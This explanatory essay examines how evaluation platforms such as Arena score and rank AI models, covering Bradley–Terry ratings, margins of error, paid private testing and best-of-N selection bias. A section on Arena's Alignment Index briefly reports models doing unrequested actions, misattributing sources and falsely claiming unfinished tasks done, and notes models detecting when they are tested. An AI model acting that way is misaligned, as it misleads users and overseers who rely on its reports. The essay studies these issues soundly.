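# How the Incentives of Evaluation Platforms Shape Which AI Capability Claims Look Credible

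## How test results become public claims about AI capability

Developers, the companies and groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, compete partly through claims about what their models can do, such as that a new model is the best at mathematics or the one users like most. These claims usually rest on tests run by evaluators, which include companies, nonprofits, university groups and government bodies. An evaluator gives several models the same kind of task, scores the answers and publishes a number or a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who rely on the resulting rankings: users choosing a model, organisations buying one, investors deciding which laboratory to fund, and researchers looking for techniques worth copying. Most of them see the result as a headline, several steps removed from the test.

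### Three kinds of institution

An arena-style leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a battle, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into one score per model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known example, Chatbot Arena, as an academic project in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now Arena, a company that, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. On 22 November 2026, its leaderboard for everyday chat ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critique of the platform, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) attribute its rise to a real gap in existing tests. They write that multiple-choice exams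 revealed little about how chatbots handle people's open-ended requests, while Arena's users bring new questions every day.

In public competitions, an older form of evaluation, an organiser sets the tasks, deadline and scoring rules, and developers enter their systems. Singh and colleagues cite two early series in language technology, TREC for text search and WMT for machine translation. Unlike most comparisons between AI models, a competition tests all entrants on the same questions under the same rules. The result covers only the systems that developers chose to enter, as measured under the organiser's rules.

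Developers also run their own evaluations, or pay others to run them, and publish the scores on launch day. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, reported a score of 37.5% for the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In a document like this, the developer picks the tests, the settings and the rival models for comparison.

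Outside evaluators can also depend on the developer, at least for access. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines nine tests into one index, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026, while Google was still limiting the model to selected users. Carbon came first in four of the nine tests but did not lead in coding or office work. A different set of tests might have ranked another model first.

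### From battles to a score

In its announcement, Google also said that Gemini 3 Pro led Arena's ranking "with a breakthrough score of 1501 Elo". People made decisions at every step that led to this claim, and the steps are much the same for any model on an arena-style leaderboard.

The score of 1501 was available on launch day because it was based on votes cast before the release, according to VentureBeat, which described it as preliminary. Google had therefore already chosen which version to enter and when. Arena's rules let developers privately test several unreleased versions under code names before going public. Arena's visitors then supplied the prompts and the votes. These visitors were not a random sample of the public or of the people who would later pay for the model.

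Arena decides which models meet and which votes count. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed publicly. Its chance of appearing in a battle is "typically uniform", but Arena adjusts it at its discretion and may retire a model from battles. Only votes cast while both models are anonymous count toward the score.

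Arena has also changed which votes it counts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company had been converting a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and in May it began to count those votes. The new battles had longer and harder prompts and more coding. In them, users also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a correction for each of these new biases. The corrections look sensible, and Arena announced them publicly, but scores in late 2026 are based on a different mix of questions from the one behind Gemini 3 Pro's 1501.

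To get from votes to scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for judging competitors by their results against one another. It gives every AI model a single strength, R, and supposes that model A beats model B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so Arena's software finds the set of strengths that makes the users' votes most probable. This Bradley–Terry fit gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A plain average of wins would be simpler, but it would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents.

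Only differences in strength matter in the formula. Add the same amount to every model and no prediction changes, which means that a score of 1501 has no meaning by itself. Arena stretches the strengths onto the scale familiar from chess ratings (hence "Elo", the name of the chess system that Arena used at first). On that scale, a model that leads another by d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

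According to Singh and colleagues, the method requires that the battles be a fair sample of each model's performance, that chains of matchups link all the models, and that strength be consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. The second condition is easy to meet on a busy platform. The other two depend on how people use the models and on what the evaluator and the developers do.

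Uneven numbers of battles can also distort rankings. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported that a University of Michigan comparison of ranking methods found Bradley–Terry accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons; otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating method used in competitive video gaming, gave steadier results. Arena has since added a reweighting step meant to treat models with few battles fairly, so the finding may apply less to its current scores than to its 2024 scores.

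### What a gap in scores is worth

Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the top model on Arena, a closely watched ranking, beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for evenly matched models. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42)).

Model scores have since moved closer together. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduced a table from mid-November 2026 in which the first model had 1,526 points and the twentieth had 1,487. With a 39-point gap, the first model would be expected to beat the twentieth about 56% of the time.

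Identical models can receive different scores on Arena. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

| Comparison on Arena | Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| First and second place, 22 November 2026 | 7 | 51% |
| Two scores for one identical model, March 2025 | 17 | 52% |
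| First and twentieth place, mid-November 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| First and twentieth place, March 2026 | 56 | 58% |
| A large gap, for scale | 400 | 91% |

The identical copies received different scores because each score comes from a limited sample of votes. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range around the score. If Arena repeated the voting many times with new voters, about 95 in every 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true score. The company's published ranking software, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, can calculate these ranges along with the scores.

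A model that has 4,273 votes and wins about half its battles should have a 95% margin of about ±10 points on its score. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,273), or roughly 0.76 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.5 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven points of score.

This calculation ignores ties and treats the opponents' scores as exact, yet ±10 is the margin in IT之家's table for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,273 votes at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic, had 84,375 votes and a margin of ±3. Halving the margin takes about four times as many votes.

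The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the votes. It doesn't widen if the voters are unlike the reader, or if a developer tried ten versions and kept the one with the best score.

### From score to rank to headline

Ranks are fragile because the gaps between scores are small and the margins of error are several points. Arena therefore publishes both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties allowed. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could plausibly hold. The best is one plus the number of models whose entire score interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose score interval extends above the bottom of this model's.

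The rule gives Gemini 4 Carbon, officially first, a spread from first to third when applied to the rounded figures in the mid-November table. Claude Opus 4.6, officially sixth, has a spread from third to at least tenth. The raw rank understates the uncertainty in a model's position, while the spread overstates it because it is calculated as if one model were at the bottom of its range and all its rivals were at the top of theirs.

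Journalists and developers mostly quote the raw rank. IT之家's headline that week said Gemini 4 Carbon had stormed to the top on its debut, but the article said Carbon led Google's own Gemini 4 Argon by four points, within the margin of error, and called the two tied.

A week later, Google's models took the top three places, and the Chinese news site DoNews ran an article by 杨 (2026) titled *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* ("Gemini 4 series sweeps top three on Arena's text leaderboard"). The sweep was real by Arena's rules, but third-placed Gemini 4 Neon and fourth-placed Muse Wonder, from Meta, both had 1,512 points, so it depended on a difference of less than a point.

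Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1501 lost its qualifications in the same way. VentureBeat kept the word "preliminary", but Fortune (2025) wrote that the model had scored 1501, "topping virtually every other LLM" (large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot). Fortune's sentence contained nothing false, but it left out the margin and the pre-release votes, so a reader would have needed to visit Arena to learn how meaningful the lead was.

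Developers also choose which ranking to quote. On 22 November, Arena (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by seven points overall but by one point on prompts about software and information technology. 杨 reported that on Arena's separate ranking of models that carry out tasks with tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. Each developer can find a ranking on which its model does well, and a launch announcement has room for only a few.

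### Accuracy, meaning and openness to checking

People who complain about rankings often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the score is accurate, whether it measures what readers think it measures, and whether readers could tell if something were wrong with it.

A published score is accurate if it is close to the score that unlimited, fairly gathered votes would produce. More votes reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from how the votes were gathered or selected.

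Even an accurate score can mislead readers about what it measures. Arena's chat ranking records which answers its visitors prefer. IT之家 prints a standing note above its weekly rankings, warning that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and don't test absolute ability. Preference is reasonable to measure, and it may be most of what matters for a chatbot. But a company choosing a model to review contracts or write medical software needs to know whether the model's answers are correct, and the voters may be unable to judge that.

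Competition for rank can widen the gap between what a score measures and what readers want it to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as an instrument of control. Singh and colleagues quote his remark and the popular version, now known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When developers aren't competing for rank, the answers that voters prefer may be a fair guide to general quality. Once a high rank brings customers, developers have reason to work on whatever wins votes, whether or not it is useful. Goodhart's law implies that rankings tend to drift from the quality they once tracked, but determining how far a particular ranking has drifted requires evidence about that ranking.

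Readers' ability to detect a problem depends on what the evaluator publishes. Arena does fairly well by the standards of the field. It has released its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, and it keeps public records of retired models and changes in method. Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with this material, and outsiders can rerun the calculation on the released votes. But they cannot check what Arena withholds. When a developer tests an unreleased model, Arena sends the result to the developer privately, so a reader who sees one high score cannot tell how many other versions the developer tried.

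## Who pays evaluators and what the payment buys

Arena now sells a service that includes the private test results it sends to developers. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models Arena also ranks in public. In the TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the journalist Rebecca Bellan discussed with Arena's founders whether this is a conflict of interest. It is, because Arena has a financial reason to keep those three companies happy. Whether the conflict has changed any ranking is harder to determine, and depends partly on what the payment buys and partly on what Arena would lose if a customer left.

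### From research project to $3.1 billion company

Arena had no customers at first. *LMArena*, Zhang's profile published by the investment firm Contrary, reports that the project relied on volunteers, academic funding and sponsors, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. When the founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, Arena wrote that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model," though it already knew that AI companies wanted a neutral evaluation service.

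In May 2025 Arena announced $100 million of seed funding. a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the round, which valued Arena at $600 million according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). Arena promised in its announcement that it would never sacrifice "community trust or great science" to make money. In the same announcement, Lightspeed partner Bucky Moore called Arena's record of votes "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said leading laboratories already relied on it to improve their products.

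Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, that September. By January 2026, the service's annualised sales (recent sales scaled up to twelve months) exceeded $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Arena raised another $150 million that month. Its post on the round, *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), attributed the sales growth to competition between AI laboratories, which needed feedback on how to improve their models.

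By June, Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, or a little over $8 million a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's chief executive acknowledged this income depends on consumption and is not recurring. Customers pay for the testing they use, so a developer that is unhappy or between launches can spend less straight away. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), wrongly described the $100 million as predictable income from subscription contracts.

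In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. That brought the total it had raised to $450 million in about seventeen months. The valuation was roughly 31 times the annualised revenue Arena had reported in June. Investors pay that much only if they expect a company to grow a lot, and the obvious way for Arena to grow is to sell more testing.

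Some of Arena's investors have also invested in AI developers. Khosla Ventures was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025. Because these developers are rivals, the investments don't give Arena a reason to favour one company, but they are a reason to doubt that a small developer without such backers has much support among Arena's owners.

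Arena announced a new ranking, the Alignment Index, along with the October round. It is meant to measure how far models stray from what people want of them in real use. According to 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index covers three kinds of misbehaviour: doing things the user never asked for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished tasks that are unfinished. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in use. Arena began by asking visitors which answer they preferred, and now also publishes judgments on how far people can trust its customers' products.

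### What developers get for their money

The launch post for AI Evaluations lists three things a customer receives: a detailed evaluation based on visitors' feedback, a representative sample of that feedback so that the customer can check the result, and a guaranteed delivery date. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, Arena charges by the number of battles, votes and prompts a test uses. The voters, about five million people by Sacra's count, are not paid.

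Sacra's title compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences. Like Nielsen, Arena sells companies information about how the public responds to their products. But television networks and advertisers both pay for audience figures, and their interests are opposed because a network gains from a high figure and an advertiser doesn't want to overpay for airtime. Zhang describes AI developers as Arena's primary customers, though it also sells to businesses that are choosing a model.

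Zhang links demand for Arena's service to developers' spending on both research and marketing. These budgets give developers different reasons to pay. Researchers deciding which version of a model to release want an accurate result, because a flattering one could lead them to release the wrong version. Marketing departments want a high place on a list that journalists read. Arena can give researchers honest results without harming anyone's interests. The risk of bias comes from marketing buyers, who would be happy with a score that was too high.

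Arena says that no one can buy a rank and that developers don't pay to have released models tested. In the launch post for its paid service, Arena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to keep a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models. It also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and for developers that let anyone download their models.

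Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force from the end of April, bars Arena from pausing or stopping a test of a public model once it has started, and requires it to publish the score. A customer therefore can't suppress a bad result by complaining during the test. Developers may still withdraw unreleased models at any time.

Design Arena is a smaller platform that also lets the public use models for free and sells the results to developers. It has grown similarly. Sacra estimates that it reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, less than a year after it began approaching large customers. Leading developers pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, diagnosis of a model's weaknesses, and "launch-day benchmarking", which means having a score ready when the model comes out. Most of the money comes from a few customers.

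### Evaluators with something else to sell

Arena sells evaluations, while several of its competitors make their money by selling developers material for training models and publish rankings on the side.

Scale AI started in 2016 by hiring people to label data, and it also runs a group of rankings called SEAL, after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale for $14.8 billion, according to Zhang. Three months later Scale launched SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of contributors in more than 100 countries and can break down the results by region, profession and age (Bloomberg Government, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). This design has an advantage over a single ranking based on whoever visits a website, but a company 49% owned by Meta is ranking Meta's models against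 those of its rivals.

Surge AI and Mercor likewise sell data to developers and publish leaderboards. Surge AI grew to more than $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2024 without outside investors. Sacra reports that Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade models' answers, and charges AI laboratories between $60 and $200 an hour for their work. Riley (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026 to sell evaluations of AI agents to large businesses.

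A data vendor can produce a misleading ranking without favouring anyone. Suppose it hires lawyers to write practice tasks for its customers and similar lawyers to write its public test of legal work. A developer that bought many practice tasks will probably do better on the test, because its model has trained on the same style of problem. The score would be accurate, but the ranking would overstate how much better that model is at law in general. The size of this effect is unknown for all three vendors.

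A vendor in a growing market can survive losing one very large customer. Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach, yet within months it was negotiating to double its valuation, and it got the price it wanted (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). But Meta left over security, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a vendor that published an unflattering ranking.

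Other evaluators depend less on developers. Artificial Analysis, the company with the nine-test index, publishes its main results free and sells research subscriptions to businesses. A subscriber choosing between models wants to know which is better and has no reason to prefer a particular winner. But the company also does private benchmarking for AI companies, which gives it some of the same conflict of interest as Arena.

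METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models can carry out long tasks, relies on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations. This removes the most direct financial reason to please developers, but METR still needs their permission to test unreleased models. Donors can also have preferences, and those who give because they worry about dangerous AI may find an alarming result more interesting than a dull one.

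| Evaluator | Who mainly pays | What they buy | What one departure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Design Arena | Developers | Private tests, user feedback, quick results | A large share of revenue, if few developers supply most of it |
| Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor | Developers | Training data and expert graders | Data sales, which are the main business |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses and AI companies | Research subscriptions, private benchmarking | Little for a subscriber, more for a developer |
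| METR | Donors | Public research | A grant, or access to a model if a developer withdraws |

The number of customers matters as much as who they are. An evaluator that earns equal amounts from five developers loses 20% of its revenue when one leaves. With 500 subscribers paying equal amounts, it loses 0.2%, and no single subscriber can put much pressure on it.

Yupp, a platform founded in 2024, shows what can happen when developers don't pay enough. It let people try many models free and planned to sell their judgments to AI laboratories. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories but closed on 31 March 2026, saying it had not found a strong enough market for its product, as 凤凰网 reported. Yupp's late entry, when Arena was already famous, may also explain its failure. Still, a vote-based platform with no other source of money survives only if developers find it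 useful enough to pay for it.

### Why many winners are good for business

A platform can gain from certain kinds of result regardless of who wins. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025), then a partner at the investor a16z, describes a loop in which more models attract more users, whose votes attract more models. A clear winner helps sustain this loop because it gives journalists a headline and the winning developer something to announce, and each announcement sends new visitors to the platform. A finding that eleven models are too close to separate does none of this, even when it describes the data better.

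A platform also benefits when the top-ranked model changes often. If one model stayed first for a year, visitors would have little reason to come back and rivals would have less reason to pay for another test. Arena wrote in 2025 that its users come to explore "the best and newest AI models".

When a platform adds rankings, there are more new leaders to write about. Arena began with one ranking for chat. By the start of 2026 it was also collecting votes on images, video, search and web development, and it has since added agents and alignment. If a platform has twenty rankings and each changes leader every ten weeks on average, there will be about two new leaders a week.

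Categories also spread the prizes around. Imagine ten equally good developers and twenty independent rankings, each of which amounts to a fair draw between the ten. A given developer has a 90% chance of missing first place in any one ranking, so its chance of topping at least one of the twenty is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. On average, between eight and nine of the ten developers could truthfully advertise a first place, and about one time in five, all ten could. None of them is better than the others.

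Real rankings are correlated, because a model that writes well will tend to do well at both chat and creative writing, and the same visitors may vote in both. If twenty rankings were equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance of at least one first place would drop to 41%. If all twenty always agreed, it would be 10%. Developers also differ in ability, so the strongest get more than an equal share of first places and the weakest may never get one.

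In autumn 2026, three of Arena's most important customers each had a ranking that suited them. Google led the chat ranking, Anthropic led the ranking of models that use tools, and OpenAI had several models near the top of the new Alignment Index.

Separate rankings can be useful because models have different strengths, and a company buying a coding assistant is right to ignore the chat ranking. But Arena charges by volume, which rewards it for adding categories whether or not readers need them. To tell a useful category from a commercial one, a reader would need to know whether it reliably separates models that differ on the job in question, and whether Arena would have kept it if no developer had done well.

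### When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

Arena's best defence is that selling ranks would destroy its own product. Sacra agrees in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that the business works only if people believe the public ranking is not for sale. Even a mistaken suspicion could drive away the visitors who vote and the businesses that pay. Midha, whose firm had just invested, listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among Arena's substantial challenges.

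Reputation protects readers only when being caught cheating is both likely and expensive for the platform. Suppose a developer worth $10 million a year to a platform hints that it will leave unless the platform slightly favors its model. Suppose also that getting caught would cost the platform $100 million of business. (Both figures are invented.) If p is the chance of being caught, the expected cost of cheating is p × $100 million, so cheating is more profitable whenever p is below 10%.

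If Arena blatantly inflated a paying customer's score, it would be fairly likely to be caught. It publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, and its paying customers are rivals with skilled staff and strong reasons to complain if one of them gets special treatment. An increase of four or five points would be much harder to detect, because it is smaller than the margin of error on many new models and smaller than the gap between the two scores that Singh and colleagues got for identical copies of one model.

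Rivalry between customers also protects only against bias that favors one customer over the others. OpenAI would object to a rule that helped Google alone, but it has much less reason to object to one that helps every developer with a large testing budget. The developers harmed by such a rule are the ones whose departure would cost Arena the least.

How much exposure hurts an evaluator depends on who finds out and whether they can leave. Arena's reputation suffered in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 had ranked high using a different version of the model from the one Meta released, and Singh and colleagues published their critique the same month. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that people had been complaining about the ranking for some time, and that he had long been suspicious of it because his favorite model for daily work ranked twentieth.

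Three weeks later Arena announced its $100 million of funding, and within fourteen months its annualised revenue grew from zero to $100 million. Arena had responded to the criticism, and customers may have concluded that the problems were fixed or overstated. But the people who complained most were researchers and bloggers, who paid Arena nothing. The criticised practices had done little harm to the developers who later became customers, and had benefited some of them.

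Voters are not a strong check either. Janie Gu, a product manager at Scale AI, told Bloomberg that contributors to SEAL Showdown see taking part as a perk because it gives them free use of models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Arena also gives its visitors free access. Someone who comes for free access has no particular reason to leave if the ranking is slightly wrong.

### What would count as evidence of bias

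An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it could gain by favouring someone, and it is biased if its results actually do favour someone. Conflicts of interest are easy to establish from public information about who pays, and those of Arena and the data vendors are beyond dispute. Showing bias requires evidence from the results themselves.

Arena's most criticised practices predate its paid evaluation service, which makes it hard to argue that payment caused them. By its own account, Arena began evaluating models for developers in March 2024, when it was still a university project. Singh and colleagues published their objections to private testing and uneven sampling in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling AI Evaluations. They argued that the rules favoured large developers, which is a serious charge, but they did not show that Arena changed a score in return for money. Academic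 funding and sponsorship had not prevented these practices. The paid service has made them harder to give up, because private testing is now a large part of what Arena sells.

Researchers could test directly whether payment affects rank by comparing developers that became customers at different times. The test is whether their models rose more on Arena after the first payment than on tests run by evaluators with no such customers. A larger rise on Arena would not by itself show favouritism, since a developer that buys feedback from Arena's voters should get better at pleasing them anyway. Researchers would also need to know who paid, how much and from what date. Arena's April 2026 policy details how a model gets onto the leaderboard, but does not commit the company to publishing any of those three facts.

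## Private testing and the choice of which scores to publish

A developer that tests several unreleased models on Arena sees all the results before the public sees any. It can then release the highest-scoring model and say nothing about the others. This practice is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of models tested. It raises published scores even when all N models are equally good, and it doesn't require the developer to make false statements or Arena to favour the developer.

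### How picking the winner raises its score

A developer often trains several candidate models that differ only in the final stage of training or the settings used for it. It enters them on Arena under code names, and Arena removes each model once it has enough votes, at least 1,000 under the current policy. The developer then chooses one model to release, and Arena publishes a score for that model only.

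Every score is partly luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1,500, and each measured score has a standard error of ten points. The highest measured score will be about 1,515 on average. If the developer releases that variant, its published score will be about 15 points too high, even though Arena counted every vote correctly. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

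Singh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever measured scores vary at all. If a single score has probability F of falling below some mark, then N independent scores all fall below it with probability F^N, which is smaller. The highest score therefore tends to be higher than a typical one. Arena's Bradley–Terry calculation can't correct for this because it assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample of its performance, which isn't true of a variant chosen because it did well.

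A score's margin of error is less reliable when the developer picked that score from many private tests. A 95% confidence interval should lie entirely above the true score only 2.5% of the time. But if a developer tests 27 identical variants and keeps the highest score, that score's interval lies entirely above the true score about half the time (1 − 0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.495).

### Counting models that nobody had announced

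The best evidence on private testing comes from a company that competes on Arena. In November 2024, researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, asked Arena why one of their models seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial rivals. They learned during those discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. The researchers later wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* with colleagues at universities and at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the platform. They disclose in the paper that several of them had entered models on Arena. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Cohere may be among the developers that Arena's practices hurt most.

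Arena leaves private variants' battles out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues collected their own. Between January and March 2025, their script opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" Most models named their maker. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script's votes didn't count toward any model's score. As a further precaution, the script asked an easy follow-up question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

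On the main chat leaderboard, the script found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google had ten and Amazon seven. A smaller scrape of the leaderboard for models that read images found 16 more from Meta. The startup Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A model's account of who made it can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt on to another model, said they were ChatGPT. But 20 of the 27 Meta variants identified themselves as Meta's at least eight times each. The evidence for the other seven is weaker because it rests on only 18 answers in total. In 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other developers. Meta's large lead over other developers may partly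 reflect timing, since the three months of scraping happened to cover the preparations for Llama 4's launch.

Rapid changes at the top of the ranking suggest that the practice started earlier. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer is unlikely to top the ranking twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because Google could have been preparing two releases for other reasons.

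It is less clear whether Arena gave large developers special access. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the platform's team said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. Cohere itself had tested nine variants since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But most or all of those nine came after Cohere had learned of the practice, and six of the Cohere variants that the scrape found were part of the researchers' own investigation. Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants. Private testing was therefore never a secret, but a small laboratory that read the rules might not have realised that it could enter ten versions of the same model.

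The scrape also couldn't reveal how the private variants scored. Singh and colleagues report in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that one developer tested 27 variants before releasing a model publicly in second place. Outsiders don't know how far apart the 27 scores were, or how much they influenced Meta's choice. Some of the variants may have been candidates for different products. The count shows that Meta could choose among many variants, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

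### Two trials with Cohere's own models

Singh and colleagues entered pairs of Cohere's models in Arena to measure the gain directly. They limited each trial to two variants to avoid wasting voters' time. The first pair were identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that processes images, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069.

Arena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals it had supplied. According to the LMArena reply, the higher score had a margin of ±27 points, and the lower one, which Arena gave as 1,054, had a margin of about ±20. The intervals overlap widely, and Arena concluded that there was no evidence of a difference in underlying performance.

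The two models were the same, so there could hardly have been a real difference between them. With margins that wide, the scores of identical copies will differ by about 14 points on average by chance, so the observed gap was ordinary. But Singh and colleagues were showing that a developer can exploit such chance differences. If it enters two copies and publishes only the better score, it will gain about seven points on average at this level of error.

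The second pair were different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere considered both good enough to release, and each did slightly better than the other on some of the company's internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them. If the margins of error were similar to those in the first trial, luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about one time in forty, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The size of the difference is less certain, because Singh and colleagues describe the two figures as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained," which may mean the typical gap was smaller.

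The trials confirm that best-of-N selection works on the real platform and that variants' scores can differ by more than chance. Two pairs of models from one developer are too few to estimate how much Meta or Google gained.

### The claim of a hundred points

The most widely repeated estimate came from a simulation by Singh and colleagues. They drew the "true" scores of a set of variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and kept the highest, repeating this 100 times for each number of variants up to 50. They reported that the best of ten variants scored about 100 points above the average.

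An appendix to the same version gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which can't come from the same bell curve as a gain of 100 points from ten. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. The highest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 above, so a gain of 50 implies about 27.

Arena objected mainly to this choice of spread. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, its team wrote that the result was "entirely driven" by the variance the researchers had picked, and that the simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model at all. Arena is right about the variance. With a standard deviation of 65, two versions of the same model would typically differ by more than 70 points, more than the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena in March 2026. Late-stage candidates from one developer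 are unlikely to be that far apart. The two Aya-Vision-32B variants, which Singh and colleagues chose as a realistic example, differed by about half as much.

News coverage left out the assumptions behind the estimate. The Decoder wrote that in "controlled experiments" ten entries could gain a model around 100 points, even when the differences between versions were minimal, but the figure came from a simulation in which the differences were very large. The researchers later stopped emphasising it. The NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for the gain, and the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues still include a different simulation, in which only one of two developers tests in private, but put no number on the advantage.

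Arena also ran its own simulation, starting from real platform data. It entered up to 50 identical variants and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. In the LMArena reply, the team added that this gain would shrink toward zero as new visitors voted on the released model.

Singh and colleagues took up the same case in an appendix to their revised version of May 2025 and calculated a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their formula uses √(2 ln N) for the expected maximum of N draws, which is accurate only for extremely large N. For N = 50 it gives 2.80, but the correct value is about 2.25, which lowers the gain to 14 points. Arena's 11 points would follow from a standard error of about five. The sample results that Arena published with its ranking software show standard errors of roughly three to eight points, so the two sides nearly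 agree on the gain from identical variants.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about variants that truly differ. With a spread of 20 points between variants, the appendix puts the gain from testing 50 at about 56 points (47 with the correct value for the maximum). Singh and colleagues add that most of this gain would remain even with unlimited votes, so "selection bias does not vanish." Arena replies in *Feedback on Figure 7* that true differences are not a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

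### Separating better models from luckier ones

Some algebra settles most of this dispute. Let μ be the average true strength of a developer's variants on Arena's scale. A variant's true strength is μ + δ, where δ is how far it is above or below that average. Its measured score is μ + δ + ε, where ε is the error from having a limited number of votes. Suppose δ and ε are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations t and s.

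The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). If c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, the winner's measured lead over the average variant will be

c√(t² + s²)

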